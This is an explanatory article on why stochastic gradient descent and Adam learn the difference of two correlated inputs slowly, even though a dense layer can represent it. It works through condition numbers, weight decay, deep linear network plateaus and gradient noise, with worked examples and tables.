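# Why gradient descent may not learn a simple weighted difference that one dense layer can represent

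## What does it mean that one dense layer can represent a weighted difference?

A dense layer is a basic component of neural networks in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. A dense layer that receives two numbers, a and b, can therefore output the weighted difference a − λb, for any fixed positive λ, if its weights are 1 and −λ and its constant is 0. Engineers normally leave the choice of weights to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the error on examples. Networks trained this way often do better when the designer supplies the difference, either as an extra input or as a fixed subtraction in the architecture. It is not obvious why this helps, since the layer can already represent the difference.

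The question came up in October 2024 with the Differential Transformer, a language-model architecture that subtracts one attention map (a set of weights for mixing information from different words) from another. Readers objected that the layers after attention can already form any linear combination of its outputs, including ones with negative weights. If subtracting helps, they argued, the model should learn those negative weights in training without a built-in subtraction.

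The objection that "a dense layer can do that already" is a good one, and its algebra is correct. If two architectures can compute the same functions, an improvement from one to the other might come from better tuning or from parameters saved elsewhere, and anyone who credits the subtraction has to rule those out. The architecture's developers accept the algebra. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grants that a standard Transformer could in theory learn the subtraction, and states as an assumption that training has difficulty reaching it. The disagreement is therefore about what a model learns in training, which is a separate question from what a dense layer can represent.

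### From two numbers to two vectors

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. In most networks it then passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A dense layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a network as a chain of such layers, each with a matrix of weights and a vector of biases, with the nonlinear function in between. A dense layer with no nonlinear function after it is a linear layer.

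A weighted difference is one of the few targets that a purely linear model, the weakest kind of network, can represent exactly. Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that such a model amounts to linear regression and fails on any interesting nonlinear problem.

Now let a and b be vectors with d entries each, and suppose the layer should output all d differences. It reads 2d numbers and produces d, so its weight matrix has d rows and 2d columns. The solution is the block matrix

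[I, −λI],

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Of the 2d² weights, 2d do something and the rest must be zero. For d = 300 that is 600 useful weights among 180,000.

Often nobody needs the difference itself, only something that the next layer computes from it with a weight matrix W₀. Then the identity is

W₀(a − λb) = [W₀, −λW₀] applied to a and b stacked on top of each other.

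Here the right half of the layer's matrix must equal −λ times the left half, but no weight has to be zero. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015) wrote down this identity for λ = 1 in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, almost nine years before the Differential Transformer. They concluded, like its critics, that the difference adds nothing to what the model can represent.

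One dense layer can represent the weighted difference a − λb only if it receives a and b separately and λ is constant. If an earlier layer has added a and b together, no later layer can recover the difference from their sum. If λ varies with the input, λb is a product of two varying quantities, which a linear layer cannot compute.

### How training moves the weights

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The squared loss is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and correct answer. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight a little against its slope:

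new weight = old weight − η × slope,

with η a small positive number, the step size. As Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, set the methods out, plain gradient descent averages the slopes over all training examples before each step, and SGD takes them from a single example that it picks at random. In current practice it is usually a small random batch.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the layer has two weights, both starting at zero, and no bias. The first example has a = 3 and b = 2, so the correct answer is 3 − 1 = 2, but the layer outputs 0. The error, output minus correct answer, is −2. The slope of the squared error for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, which gives −12 for the weight on a and −8 for the weight on b. With η = 0.01, the step moves the weights to 0.12 and 0.08. The weight on b has to end at −0.5, but the step moved it in the wrong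 direction because, at this point, raising either weight brings the output closer to 2.

The next example has a = 2 and b = 3, and its correct answer is 0.5. The layer outputs 0.48. Because the error is small, the slopes are small too, so this example barely changes the weights, even though they are still far from 1 and −0.5. When two inputs are similar, gradient descent mostly fits what they have in common in the early steps and learns their difference late.

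### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet give a decomposition that says exactly how much of this the objection covers. Write E(f) for the expected loss of a function f on new data. Four functions matter:

- f*, the best function of any kind;
- f_F, the best function that the architecture can represent;
- f_n, the function in the architecture that fits the n training examples best;
- f̃_n, the function that the training procedure actually returned.

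The excess loss of the trained network is then a sum of three gaps:

E(f̃_n) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)].

Bottou and Bousquet call the gaps approximation error, estimation error and optimization error, and average each over the random choice of training set. Approximation error comes from what the architecture cannot represent. Estimation error comes from having limited data, so it shrinks with more examples and grows with a larger family of functions. Optimization error comes from training stopping short of the best fit to the data. Bernstein, in a lecture course on deep learning at MIT, presents the same split as three questions: does a network that fits the data exist, can I find it, and does it do well on unseen data?

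If the correct answer is a − λb, perhaps with some random noise added, a dense layer has zero approximation error. The Claim "a dense layer could do that already" means only this. It doesn't address the other two error terms, which are the only ones that a built-in subtraction could improve. Jiao and colleagues note that theoretical analyses which start from a class of functions often set one of these terms, the optimization error, to zero by assuming that training finds the exact minimum.

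Universal approximation theorems also concern only approximation error. They show that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, introduces them as an answer to the question of which families of functions bring that error to zero. The theorems establish that good weights exist, but not whether, in Halverson's words, "gradient descent will ever take you there". Recent work on what networks can express has the same limit. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, writes out suitable weights by hand, including exact pairs of 1 and −1 wherever the construction needs an absolute value, but does not claim that gradient descent consistently finds them.

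Mou and colleagues tested whether the other two terms matter for differences in practice. Their network read two sentences, turned each into a vector, and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They trained it with SGD on about 550,000 sentence pairs. Test accuracy was 79.3% when the final stage received the two vectors side by side, and 81.6% when it also received their difference. The difference alone gave 79.3%. They concluded that "optimization differs, despite the same model capacity".

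The result is suggestive but not conclusive. With 10,000 test pairs, accuracy varies by about 0.4 points depending on which pairs are chosen, so a gap of 2.3 points is probably not an accident of the test set. But the gap on the validation data was only 0.9 points, and Mou and colleagues report one figure per variant, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain with a new random start. They also penalized the squared size of the weights, and the extra input allows the same function to be computed with a smaller penalty. Computing a − b from a and b alone takes weights of 1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. With a − b as a third input, weights of 1/3, −1/3 and 2/3 compute the same thing, and their squares add up to 2/3. Some of the gain could therefore come from a change in which solution counts as best, even if SGD is no better at finding it.

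The effect does not always appear. *Instantiation* (2018), a paper on whether a model can tell which category an entity belongs to, made the same comparison, giving a model either the two word vectors side by side (2,000 numbers) or only their difference (1,000 numbers). Results were generally very close. The difference did better only on the hardest variants of the task, where the wrong candidates were very similar to the right ones. The paper's explanation is that a model given both vectors must learn which entry of one corresponds to which entry of the other.

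### One linear layer always gets there

For a single linear layer with squared loss, the prediction is linear in the weights. Along any line through the space of weights, the squared error on each example is therefore either a parabola or flat, and the average over examples has the same shape. This makes the loss convex, so it has no bad local minimum where training could get stuck at a worse loss than the best achievable one.

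One can even do without gradient descent. Setting all the slopes to zero gives a system of linear equations, and solving it is the method of least squares. In the example above the two training examples give

3w₁ + 2w₂ = 2
2w₁ + 3w₂ = 0.5

and the only solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = −0.5. Two examples and a line of school algebra recover the weighted difference exactly. Bottou and Bousquet make the same point about iterative methods: when the loss is quadratic, a single step that takes the curvature into account lands on the minimum. Plain gradient descent arrives too, given a small enough step size and enough steps.

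A dense layer can therefore learn a weighted difference when it is the only trainable layer. If a second trainable layer comes before or after it, the prediction contains products of weights, and the loss is no longer convex in the weights, even if the whole network is still linear. In the sentence-pair network, as in a Transformer, the layer that would have to do the subtracting trains at the same time as the layers that produce a and b, so convexity doesn't guarantee that it will learn the difference.

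### Four meanings of "fails to learn"

Given all this, "training fails to learn the difference" has to mean one of four things.

Gradient descent is *too slow* when the weights are moving toward the right values but have not reached them when training stops. In that case, the training loss is still falling and still above what least squares would give. For the two examples above, gradient descent with the step size from Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, 1/25, takes about 110 steps to remove 99% of the initial error in the weights. In their analysis, the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature of the loss to the flattest. The condition number is 25 here, and it gets much larger when a and b are nearly equal.

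*Not exact enough* means that the weights are close to 1 and −λ, but the task needs them closer. Let a = 100, b = 99 and λ = 1, so that the correct answer is 1. A layer with weights 1 and −0.99 outputs 1.99, so a one percent error in one weight almost doubles the result. This is optimization error again, but reducing it may take many more steps. In Bottou and Bousquet's bounds, SGD needs ten times as many steps to become ten times as accurate, because picking examples at random adds noise. Plain gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps for the same improvement.

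*Wrong on new data* means that the network fits its training examples as well as possible but has learned a different function. Suppose λ = 0.5 and b is half of a in every training example, so the correct answer is always 0.75a. Weights of 0.75 on a and 0 on b fit perfectly, but so do 0.6 and 0.3, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. On a new example with b = a, the correct answer is 0.5a, but these two solutions give 0.75a and 0.9a. The loss is still convex, but its minimum is a line of weights instead of a point. Longer training doesn't help because this is estimation error, and fixing it requires different data or a restriction on the architecture.

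*Different from run to run* means that the same procedure on the same data gives the right function for some random starts and a wrong one for others. Halverson stresses that different draws of the initial weights give different functions, so one network's prediction is only a sample from many. Runs of a single linear layer all reach the same weights if there is just one minimum, but they can end at different weights if there is a line of minima. In the example with b = a/2, every gradient step changes the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so training never changes the part of the initial weights at right angles to that direction. A run that starts at 0.4 and −0.8 finishes at 1 and −0.5, exactly the right weights. A run that starts at −0.4 and 0.8 finishes at 0.2 and 1.1, with the wrong sign on b but the same perfect training loss. The first run alone would therefore give the false impression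 that a dense layer learns the weighted difference without trouble.

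## Why is the difference of two similar inputs learned slowly?

Gradient descent on a single linear layer always learns the difference of two inputs eventually, but it can take thousands of times as many steps as learning their sum. This ratio depends on how similar the inputs are and can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Let the inputs a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation, which is then the average of ab. For example, the readings of two thermometers on opposite walls of a room both rise and fall with the room's temperature, so ρ is close to 1 and the difference between them is small. The common component is the part the inputs share, along the direction a + b, and the difference component is the part in which they differ, along a − b.

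### One step for the sum, 914 for the difference

The layer outputs w₁a + w₂b, and the correct answer is some fixed combination of a and b. Write e₁ and e₂ for the errors in the two weights, meaning the current value minus the correct one. On any example the output is then wrong by e₁a + e₂b, and half the average squared error is

L = ½(e₁² + 2ρe₁e₂ + e₂²),

because a² and b² average 1 and ab averages ρ. (The ½ is there to cancel a factor of 2 in the slopes.) The slope of L is e₁ + ρe₂ for the first weight and ρe₁ + e₂ for the second, so a gradient step with step size η gives

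new e₁ = e₁ − η(e₁ + ρe₂)

new e₂ = e₂ − η(ρe₁ + e₂).

Each error depends on the other, which makes it hard to see what happens over many steps. Adding the two lines, and then subtracting one from the other, untangles them:

new (e₁ + e₂) = (1 − η(1 + ρ)) × old (e₁ + e₂)

new (e₁ − e₂) = (1 − η(1 − ρ)) × old (e₁ − e₂).

The error in the sum of the weights and the error in their difference shrink independently, each by a constant factor per step. The covariance matrix of a and b has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, which are the variances of the inputs along the sum and difference directions. They are also the curvatures of the loss in those directions, so the condition number is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

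Let ρ = 0.99 and η = 1/1.99. The factor for the sum is 1 − 1.99/1.99 = 0, so gradient descent learns the sum in one step. The factor for the difference is 1 − 0.01/1.99, or about 0.995, so each step removes about half a percent of the remaining error. Removing 99% of the initial error takes about 914 steps. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, each with the step size that learns the sum in one step.

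| Correlation ρ | Condition number | Steps to learn the difference to within 1% | Initial loss if the target is a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 85 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 914 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 9,200 | 0.001 |

A larger step size would speed up learning the difference, but the common component limits how large it can be. Above 2/1.99, or about 1.005, every step overshoots the correct sum by more than the error it started with, and training diverges. The best constant step size here is 1. The errors in the sum and the difference then both shrink by 1% per step, though the error in the sum also flips its sign each time. The difference takes 458 steps instead of 914, and the remaining delay comes from the data.

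### Most of the loss disappears first

When the target is a − 0.5b and ρ is again 0.99, the target's covariance is 0.505 with a and 0.49 with b. Both are positive because a high b usually comes with a high a. If the weights start at zero, the first gradient step is proportional to these covariances and moves the weights to about 0.254 and 0.246. The weight on b should be −0.5, but it stays positive for the first 80 steps.

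This is hard to see from the loss. It starts at 0.13, and the first step reduces it by 96%, but the second lowers it by less than 0.0001. Someone watching the training curve could reasonably conclude that training had finished, with both weights near 0.25.

If the target is a − b itself, learning it reduces the loss even less. A layer that outputs 0 for every example has a loss of only 0.01, compared with 1.99 if the target were a + b. Gradient descent can easily fail to make this 0.01 improvement when the network has other things to learn.

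Rescaling the target to have variance 1 doesn't make training faster. The standard deviation of a − b is about 0.141, so the rescaled target is 7.07(a − b), and the loss that training can remove rises from 0.01 to 0.5. But the factor 1 − η(1 − ρ) doesn't depend on the target, so gradient descent still needs 914 steps to come within 1%. The weights also now have to grow to about 7.07 and −7.07, which is a further problem when training penalizes large weights.

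### Weight decay removes half of the difference

Weight decay is a common setting that adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. With a weight decay of 0.01, the penalty is ½ × 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²). Each direction then ends at a fraction

variance / (variance + weight decay)

of its correct value. For the sum this is 1.99/2.00, or 99.5%. For the difference it is 0.01/0.02, or 50%.

For the rescaled target, the correct weights are ±7.07, and their penalty of 0.5 equals the loss they remove. The sum of loss and penalty is therefore lowest at half those weights, which is why 50% of the difference is learned. With ρ = 0.999, the same weight decay leaves only 9%.

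The loss is still convex, and gradient descent reaches its minimum about twice as fast as before, but the minimum has moved. For the target a − 0.5b, it is now at weights of about 0.62 and −0.13 instead of 1 and −0.5, so training longer won't help, as it would if learning were only slow.

Stopping training early can also leave the difference weight too small. After 138 steps without weight decay, gradient descent has learned all of the sum but only half of the difference. If a trained network's difference weight is too small, the cause could therefore be early stopping or weight decay. Training for longer with the same settings distinguishes the two, because the weight keeps growing if training stopped too early and stays the same if weight decay is limiting it.

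### Why Adam does not repair this

Engineers rarely train large networks with plain gradient descent. They have usually used Adam, which gives every weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average, so a weight with small gradients takes relatively larger steps. This seems well suited to speeding up learning along a slow direction.

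Scaling each weight's step separately works if the slow direction belongs to a single weight. Suppose the two inputs were uncorrelated, with variances of 1.99 and 0.01. The condition number would again be 199, but dividing each weight's step by the variance of its input would reduce it to 1, so both directions would be learned equally fast.

The two similar inputs both already have variance 1, so rescaling each to unit variance changes nothing. The slow direction is a − b, which involves both weights equally, so doubling the step size of one weight speeds up the sum and the difference alike. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, takes a loss whose steep and flat directions lie along the two weights, then rotates it by 45 degrees. Per-weight rescaling completely removes the difference in curvature in the original loss but leaves the condition number of the rotated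 one unchanged. With curvatures of 1.99 and 0.01, the rotated matrix is exactly the covariance matrix of a and b.

Rescaling the two weights unequally doesn't help either. A theorem of van der Sluis, which Podorozhny cites, shows that for two weights, equal rescaling gives a condition number within a factor of 2 of the lowest possible. In this example equal rescaling is the best choice, so no per-weight step sizes can bring the condition number below 199.

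Unlike this idealized version, real Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, which only roughly approximates the curvature, and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. It also uses momentum, so each step follows an average of recent gradients. Podorozhny notes that well-tuned momentum can at best make the number of steps scale with the square root of the condition number instead of the condition number itself, which would turn 199 into about 14. But in the image-fitting networks on which he saw Adam stall, the condition number after Adam's rescaling was still between 100,000 and a million, and its square root is about 300 to 1,000.

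Existing guarantees for Adam don't show faster learning here either. *Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (Das, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the number of steps for a slightly modified Adam without momentum on losses with constant curvature. When each direction of curvature belongs to one weight, the bound grows with the number of weights or the condition number, whichever is smaller, so Adam can be much faster than gradient descent. For the two similar inputs, the general bound gives 199, the same as for gradient descent. This is an upper bound, so Adam could do better in practice, but Das and colleagues also found that it can do worse than gradient descent when the steep and flat directions are mixtures of many weights.

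Dividing by the size of the gradient can help with learning the difference, because small gradients no longer mean small steps. This benefit doesn't depend on treating the weights separately. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, analyze sign descent, which is Adam without memory of past gradients. It moves every weight by the same fixed amount, up or down depending on the sign of its slope. For the target a − b, with both weights starting at zero, the slopes are −0.01 and 0.01. Gradient descent is slow because these slopes are small. Sign descent ignores their size, so with steps of 0.01 it reaches the correct weights of 1 and −1 after 100 steps.

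That success depends on the exact step size. For a − 0.5b, sign descent with steps of 0.01 also reaches the right weights after 100 steps, but only because 25 of those steps happen to bring the sum of the weights to exactly 0.5. Steps of 0.012 miss that sum slightly. As the error in the difference shrinks, the small error in the sum eventually determines the sign of both slopes, so the two weights move up and down together forever. They stay near 0.61 and −0.11, with about half of the difference still to learn. Das and colleagues likewise found that Adam may settle above the minimum. Engineers normally shrink the step size over time, which reduces the remaining error. With random batches, though, the gradients also contain noise, and Adam divides by that noise as well.

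So Adam's performance depends on which directions the individual weights represent. DePavia and colleagues trained small two-layer networks to separate two classes of points whose ideal boundary is curved. Adam learned a curved boundary, but after they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, it learned a straight one, which was worse than the straight boundary that gradient descent finds with or without the rotation. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam also trains Transformers less well after a random rotation of the space of weights. The usual axes must therefore suit Adam better than random ones, although Maes and colleagues found some structured rotations that preserved or improved its performance. For two similar inputs, however, the usual axes, a and b, are the worst possible choice.

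### A dense layer with a hundred similar inputs

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, gave an early demonstration of the problem at a larger scale. The input is a list of n = 100 numbers, the heights of a curve at 100 evenly spaced points. The curve consists of a few straight pieces, and the task is to output where its slope changes and by how much. The exact answer is a weighted difference of three neighbouring heights,

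f(t − 1) − 2f(t) + f(t + 1),

which is zero along a straight piece and nonzero at a kink.

Neighbouring heights are nearly equal, so the inputs again have a large common component. The square of the sum of three neighbouring heights, averaged over many curves, is of order n². The average square of their weighted difference is at most of order k/n, where k is the number of straight pieces. In the experiments, n = 100 and k = 3, so n² is 10,000 and k/n is 0.03.

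A single dense layer can represent the answer exactly. It has 10,000 weights, of which 297 should be 1 or −2 and the rest zero. Training it is a convex problem with a guaranteed solution, yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues "observe a very slow rate of convergence", with clear errors at the kinks. They then tried three alternatives:

| Model | Condition number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | at least of order n^3.5 | very slow, inaccurate at the kinks |
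| Convolution (the same three weights at every point) | of order n³ | faster |
| Convolution with rescaled and rotated inputs | about 1 | quickly very accurate |
| Deeper network with ReLU | not calculated | misses detail at the kinks |

They also prove a lower bound on the training time for the dense layer. If the weights start at zero and the number of steps is at most half the condition number, the expected weight matrix is still at least 0.5 from the correct one. This holds even when every step uses all the data, so noise from random batches isn't the cause. For n = 100, n^3.5 is 10 million, so the 50,000 steps in their longest training curve are far too few unless the constant in front of n^3.5 is very small.

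The theory is stronger evidence than the experiment, for which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show pictures of two example curves after 500, 10,000 and 50,000 steps but report no error values. The comparison with the deeper network is also imperfect, because that network had to compress each curve into six numbers and then reconstruct it, which is harder than outputting the slope changes.

The convolution alone improves the condition number by a factor of only about √n, which is 10 here. Most of the gain comes from transforming each group of three neighbouring heights so that all directions have equal variance, as in the third row of the table. The convolutional architecture reduces the computation this takes, because the transformation needs a 3 × 3 matrix instead of a 100 × 100 one. Every model in the table could represent the solution well enough, but their learning times differed by orders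 of magnitude.

### A second layer adds a plateau

In a real network, other trainable layers come before or after the layer that computes the difference. The simplest model of this is a deep linear network, a stack of linear layers with no nonlinear function in between. It can represent only functions that a single linear layer can also represent, but it learns them at different speeds than a single layer does.

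Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out when each direction of the input is learned in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. In a two-layer network, the total weight u on one direction of the input is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are small, both change slowly.

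Their main formula assumes inputs with the same variance in every direction, but an appendix extends the equations to unequal variances, provided that the directions of the input line up with those of the task. That is the case for the target a − b. Let v be the input variance in the difference direction, m the correct value of u, u₀ its starting value, and t the number of steps times the step size. A single layer that starts at zero then follows

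u(t) = m(1 − e^(−vt)),

and two layers with equally strong weights follow

u(t) = m e^(2vmt) / (e^(2vmt) − 1 + m/u₀).

The single layer makes its fastest progress at the start. Two layers produce an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a fairly quick rise and then a levelling off. For ρ = 0.99 we have v = 0.01 and m = √2, the length of the weight vector (1, −1). With the earlier step size of 1/1.99 and a two-layer network that starts at a thousandth of the correct value, the formulas give these approximate numbers of steps:

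| Share of the difference learned | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 331 |
| 50% | 138 | 486 |
| 90% | 457 | 640 |
| 99% | 914 | 809 |

The second layer barely changes the total time, and in this example shortens it slightly, but it changes the shape of the training curve. When the single layer has learned half of the difference, the two-layer network has learned less than 1%. An engineer who stopped the run at that point would conclude that the network doesn't learn differences. Starting with u₀ a thousand times smaller would add 486 steps to the plateau.

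More layers make the start slower still. For L layers of equal strength, and inputs with variance 1 in every direction, Saxe and colleagues find that u grows at the rate

L × u^(2 − 2/L) × (s − u),

where s measures how strongly that direction of the input correlates with the output. For L = 1 the power of u disappears, and learning begins at full speed. For L = 2 the rate is proportional to u, and for L = 4 to u^1.5, which is much smaller when u is close to zero.

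Depth causes a second delay that doesn't depend on the variance of the inputs. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares single-layer and two-layer networks on inputs with equal variances. Up to a logarithmic factor, a single layer learns every direction in the same time, while a two-layer network needs a time proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the direction's correlation with the output. Equalizing the input variances would therefore fix the slowness in a single layer, but a deeper network would still be slow to learn a direction that correlates only weakly with the output.

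In a well-known example, a small network learns facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learns what the two animals have in common before it learns how they differ, so its prediction that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls back to zero. The weight on b in a − 0.5b similarly rises to 0.25 before falling to −0.5.

It is less clear how far this carries over to networks with nonlinear functions. In the 2013 paper, a nonlinear network trained on 32 input patterns followed the theoretical curves fairly closely, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

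The formulas also don't cover a − 0.5b when the network has only one output, because that target mixes the common component and the difference component. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) treats this case, using a two-layer linear network with one output, whose inputs have a large variance in one direction and a small, equal variance in all the others. The simulation used 30 inputs, with a variance of 21 in one direction and 1 in the rest, and a target that lay mostly outside the high-variance direction.

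In the first phase of training, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply, while the weights grew along the direction in which input and output correlate most. For a − 0.5b that direction is (0.505, 0.49), almost exactly that of the sum a + b. In the second phase, the weights turned sharply toward the correct solution while the loss declined smoothly. This phase disappeared when Watanabe and colleagues gave all directions the same variance in their analysis. A two-layer network that has to learn a − λb can thus be delayed twice, first by its small initial weights and then by the low variance of the difference component.

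### Slow directions in larger models

Research on larger models has mostly measured slow directions in general rather than the difference of two particular inputs. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) comes closest to the two-input case. It studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Its simplified model has two inputs, with variances of 1 and a small number ε. Gradient descent quickly finds weights that classify every training example correctly, but it needs a time of order 1/ε to find the rule that also works on new examples. With similar inputs, ε corresponds to 1 − ρ. A slow direction can therefore cause poor results on new data even when training accuracy is perfect, and longer training helps in that case.

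Language models also learn quickly at first and then slowly, but the shape of the loss curve alone is not evidence that a model is still learning differences. The linear layer's curve has two speeds because the layer learns common components first and differences later. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), which studies the two phases in models such as GPT-2 Small, describes the cause of the slow phase as under-explored and links it to how the weight matrices evolve.

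*Spectra* (2026) gives more direct evidence from optimizer updates. It finds that a few dominant directions in language-model training slow learning in the many small ones, which carry rarer kinds of information. This happens in two ways, both of which occur even with two inputs. First, the dominant directions limit how large the step size can be, just as the sum limits η to below 1.005. Second, they increase the averages that Adam divides by. At the start of training on a − 0.5b, the slopes for both weights are about 0.5 in size, nearly all from the common component, and Adam divides the small contribution of the difference by that same 0.5.

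If slow directions matter in practice, methods that speed up learning along them should train better models. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update of a whole weight matrix so that all its main directions get steps of similar size. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) cites speedups of up to about two times over Adam in language-model training. It proves, for a simplified setting, that Muon spreads its updates more evenly over steep and flat directions than gradient descent does, and that it reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps when the curvatures differ enough. In language models, it attributes Muon's advantage over Adam to updates that point less along steep directions. This fits the idea that flat directions hold useful information, but such updates could also speed up training for other reasons.

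*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the flat directions better. It keeps Muon's normal update and adds a second, slower form of momentum only in directions estimated to be flat. In a language model with 120 million parameters, trained for 30,000 steps with all other settings unchanged, the addition lowered the final validation loss by 0.7%, from 3.0097 to 2.9888. The loss was lower at all 138 checkpoints from step 2,600 onward, but there was only one run per method, so the checkpoints amount to a single comparison.

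## How exactly must the two weights cancel?

Ye and colleagues suggest that a Transformer has trouble learning to subtract because two sets of weights would have to become exact negatives of each other. A built-in difference may also help by removing this requirement. Small mismatches between the weights can do a lot of damage, but training corrects them quickly in a single linear layer, so the explanation needs another factor, such as noise in the gradients or inputs that are still changing.

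### A mismatch of 5%

Write the two inputs as

a = c + d/2 and b = c − d/2,

where c is the common component, with standard deviation 10, and d is the difference, with standard deviation 1. Both have mean 0 and vary independently. A linear layer with weights w₁ and w₂ then outputs

w₁a + w₂b = (w₁ + w₂)c + ½(w₁ − w₂)d.

If the target is a − b, which equals d, the correct weights are 1 and −1. With weights of 1 and −0.95, the output is 0.05c + 0.975d. The unwanted term, 0.05c, has a standard deviation of 0.5, about half that of the signal. To keep it below 1% of the signal, the weights would have to match in magnitude to within about 0.1%.

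The weights cancel c whenever they are equal and opposite, even if they are the wrong size. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give 0.5d, which is too small but contains no c, so a later layer can correct it by doubling. A later layer that receives only 0.05c + 0.975d can't separate c from d.

The weights also need to cancel much less exactly when λ is well below 1. For a − 0.5b, the correct output is 0.5c + 0.75d, which has a standard deviation of about 5. A 5% error in the weight on b adds an error of about 0.25, or 5% of the output.

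### Gradient descent fixes the mismatch first

For the target a − b, half the average squared error is

L = ½[100(w₁ + w₂)² + (½(w₁ − w₂) − 1)²].

The first term penalizes mismatch between the weights, and the second penalizes a difference of the wrong size. Weights of 1 and −0.95 give a loss of about 0.125, while weights of 0.95 and −0.95, which are both 5% too small but cancel perfectly, give only 0.00125. Gradient descent also corrects mismatch faster, because the curvature is 200 along the sum direction and 0.5 along the difference direction. With a step size η of 0.001, each step removes 20% of the mismatch but only 0.05% of the error in size.

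Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and 0.3. After 40 steps they are 0.118 and −0.118, which cancel to three decimal places but are only 12% of the correct size. Getting within 1% of the correct size takes about 9,000 steps. If both weights start at zero, their slopes are exact opposites at every step, so the weights cancel exactly throughout training.

So in a linear layer with fixed inputs, making the two weights exactly opposite is the easy part of learning the difference. This remains true when a and b are vectors and the layer has many outputs, because the weights of each output form a separate regression. Training quickly removes a mismatch in directions where the common component is large, because the loss is steep there. Where the common component is small, a mismatch lets little of it through to the output.

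The argument is weaker when the inputs are still being learned. Suppose an update to an earlier layer makes the common component 5% larger in b than in a. The unchanged weights 1 and −1 now leak 0.05c, and training has to correct them again. If the inputs keep drifting at a steady rate, the mismatch settles at about five steps' worth of drift, because each step removes a fifth of it. A leak of 0.5 would then require a drift of 1% per step, which seems fast except perhaps early in training. The linear case therefore doesn't support Ye and colleagues' explanation, but they could still be right about Transformers, which have other curvatures and step sizes and many layers changing at once.

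### Noise makes speed and precision compete

The calculation above leaves out the noise in SGD's gradients. Suppose each batch is a single example and the correct answers contain random noise with variance 1, known as label noise. Each step then pushes the weights in a partly random direction, while the curvature pulls them back toward the solution.

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) and *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) both prove a formula for where this settles. Along a direction with curvature h, if the gradient noise has variance σ², the weight keeps fluctuating with variance

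ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

Near the solution, the gradient from one example is the label noise times the input. Its variance σ² along any direction therefore equals the variance of the input in that direction, which is also the curvature h. Since σ² = h, the variance of the weights is about η/2 in every direction for small steps. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (2026) gives a quick argument for why the fluctuations scale with √η. The weights depend mainly on roughly the last 1/η steps, each of which adds noise of size η. The sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number, so the total fluctuation is about √(1/η) × η = √η.

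Each weight has variance η/2, so their sum has variance η and the leak has a standard deviation of 10√η. If the weights start at zero, learning the difference to within 1% takes about 9.2/η steps.

| Step size η | Typical leak (the signal is 1) | Steps to learn the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 9,200 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 92,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.03 | 920,000 |

Reducing the leak by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many steps. At η = 0.001, the small-step formula slightly underestimates the leak. If the inputs are normally distributed, their own randomness raises it to about 0.38. The noise also disturbs the size of the difference, but at η = 0.001 this causes an output error of only about 0.016, a twentieth of the leak.

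A version of the "exact negatives" explanation therefore does hold in the linear case. SGD finds the cancellation quickly but can't hold it precisely. This depends on both label noise and small batches. If the labels are exact, the gradient of every example is zero at the solution, so the fluctuations die out. Averaging the gradient over 100 examples would cut the leak at η = 0.001 from 0.32 to about 0.03, but each step would use 100 times as many examples.

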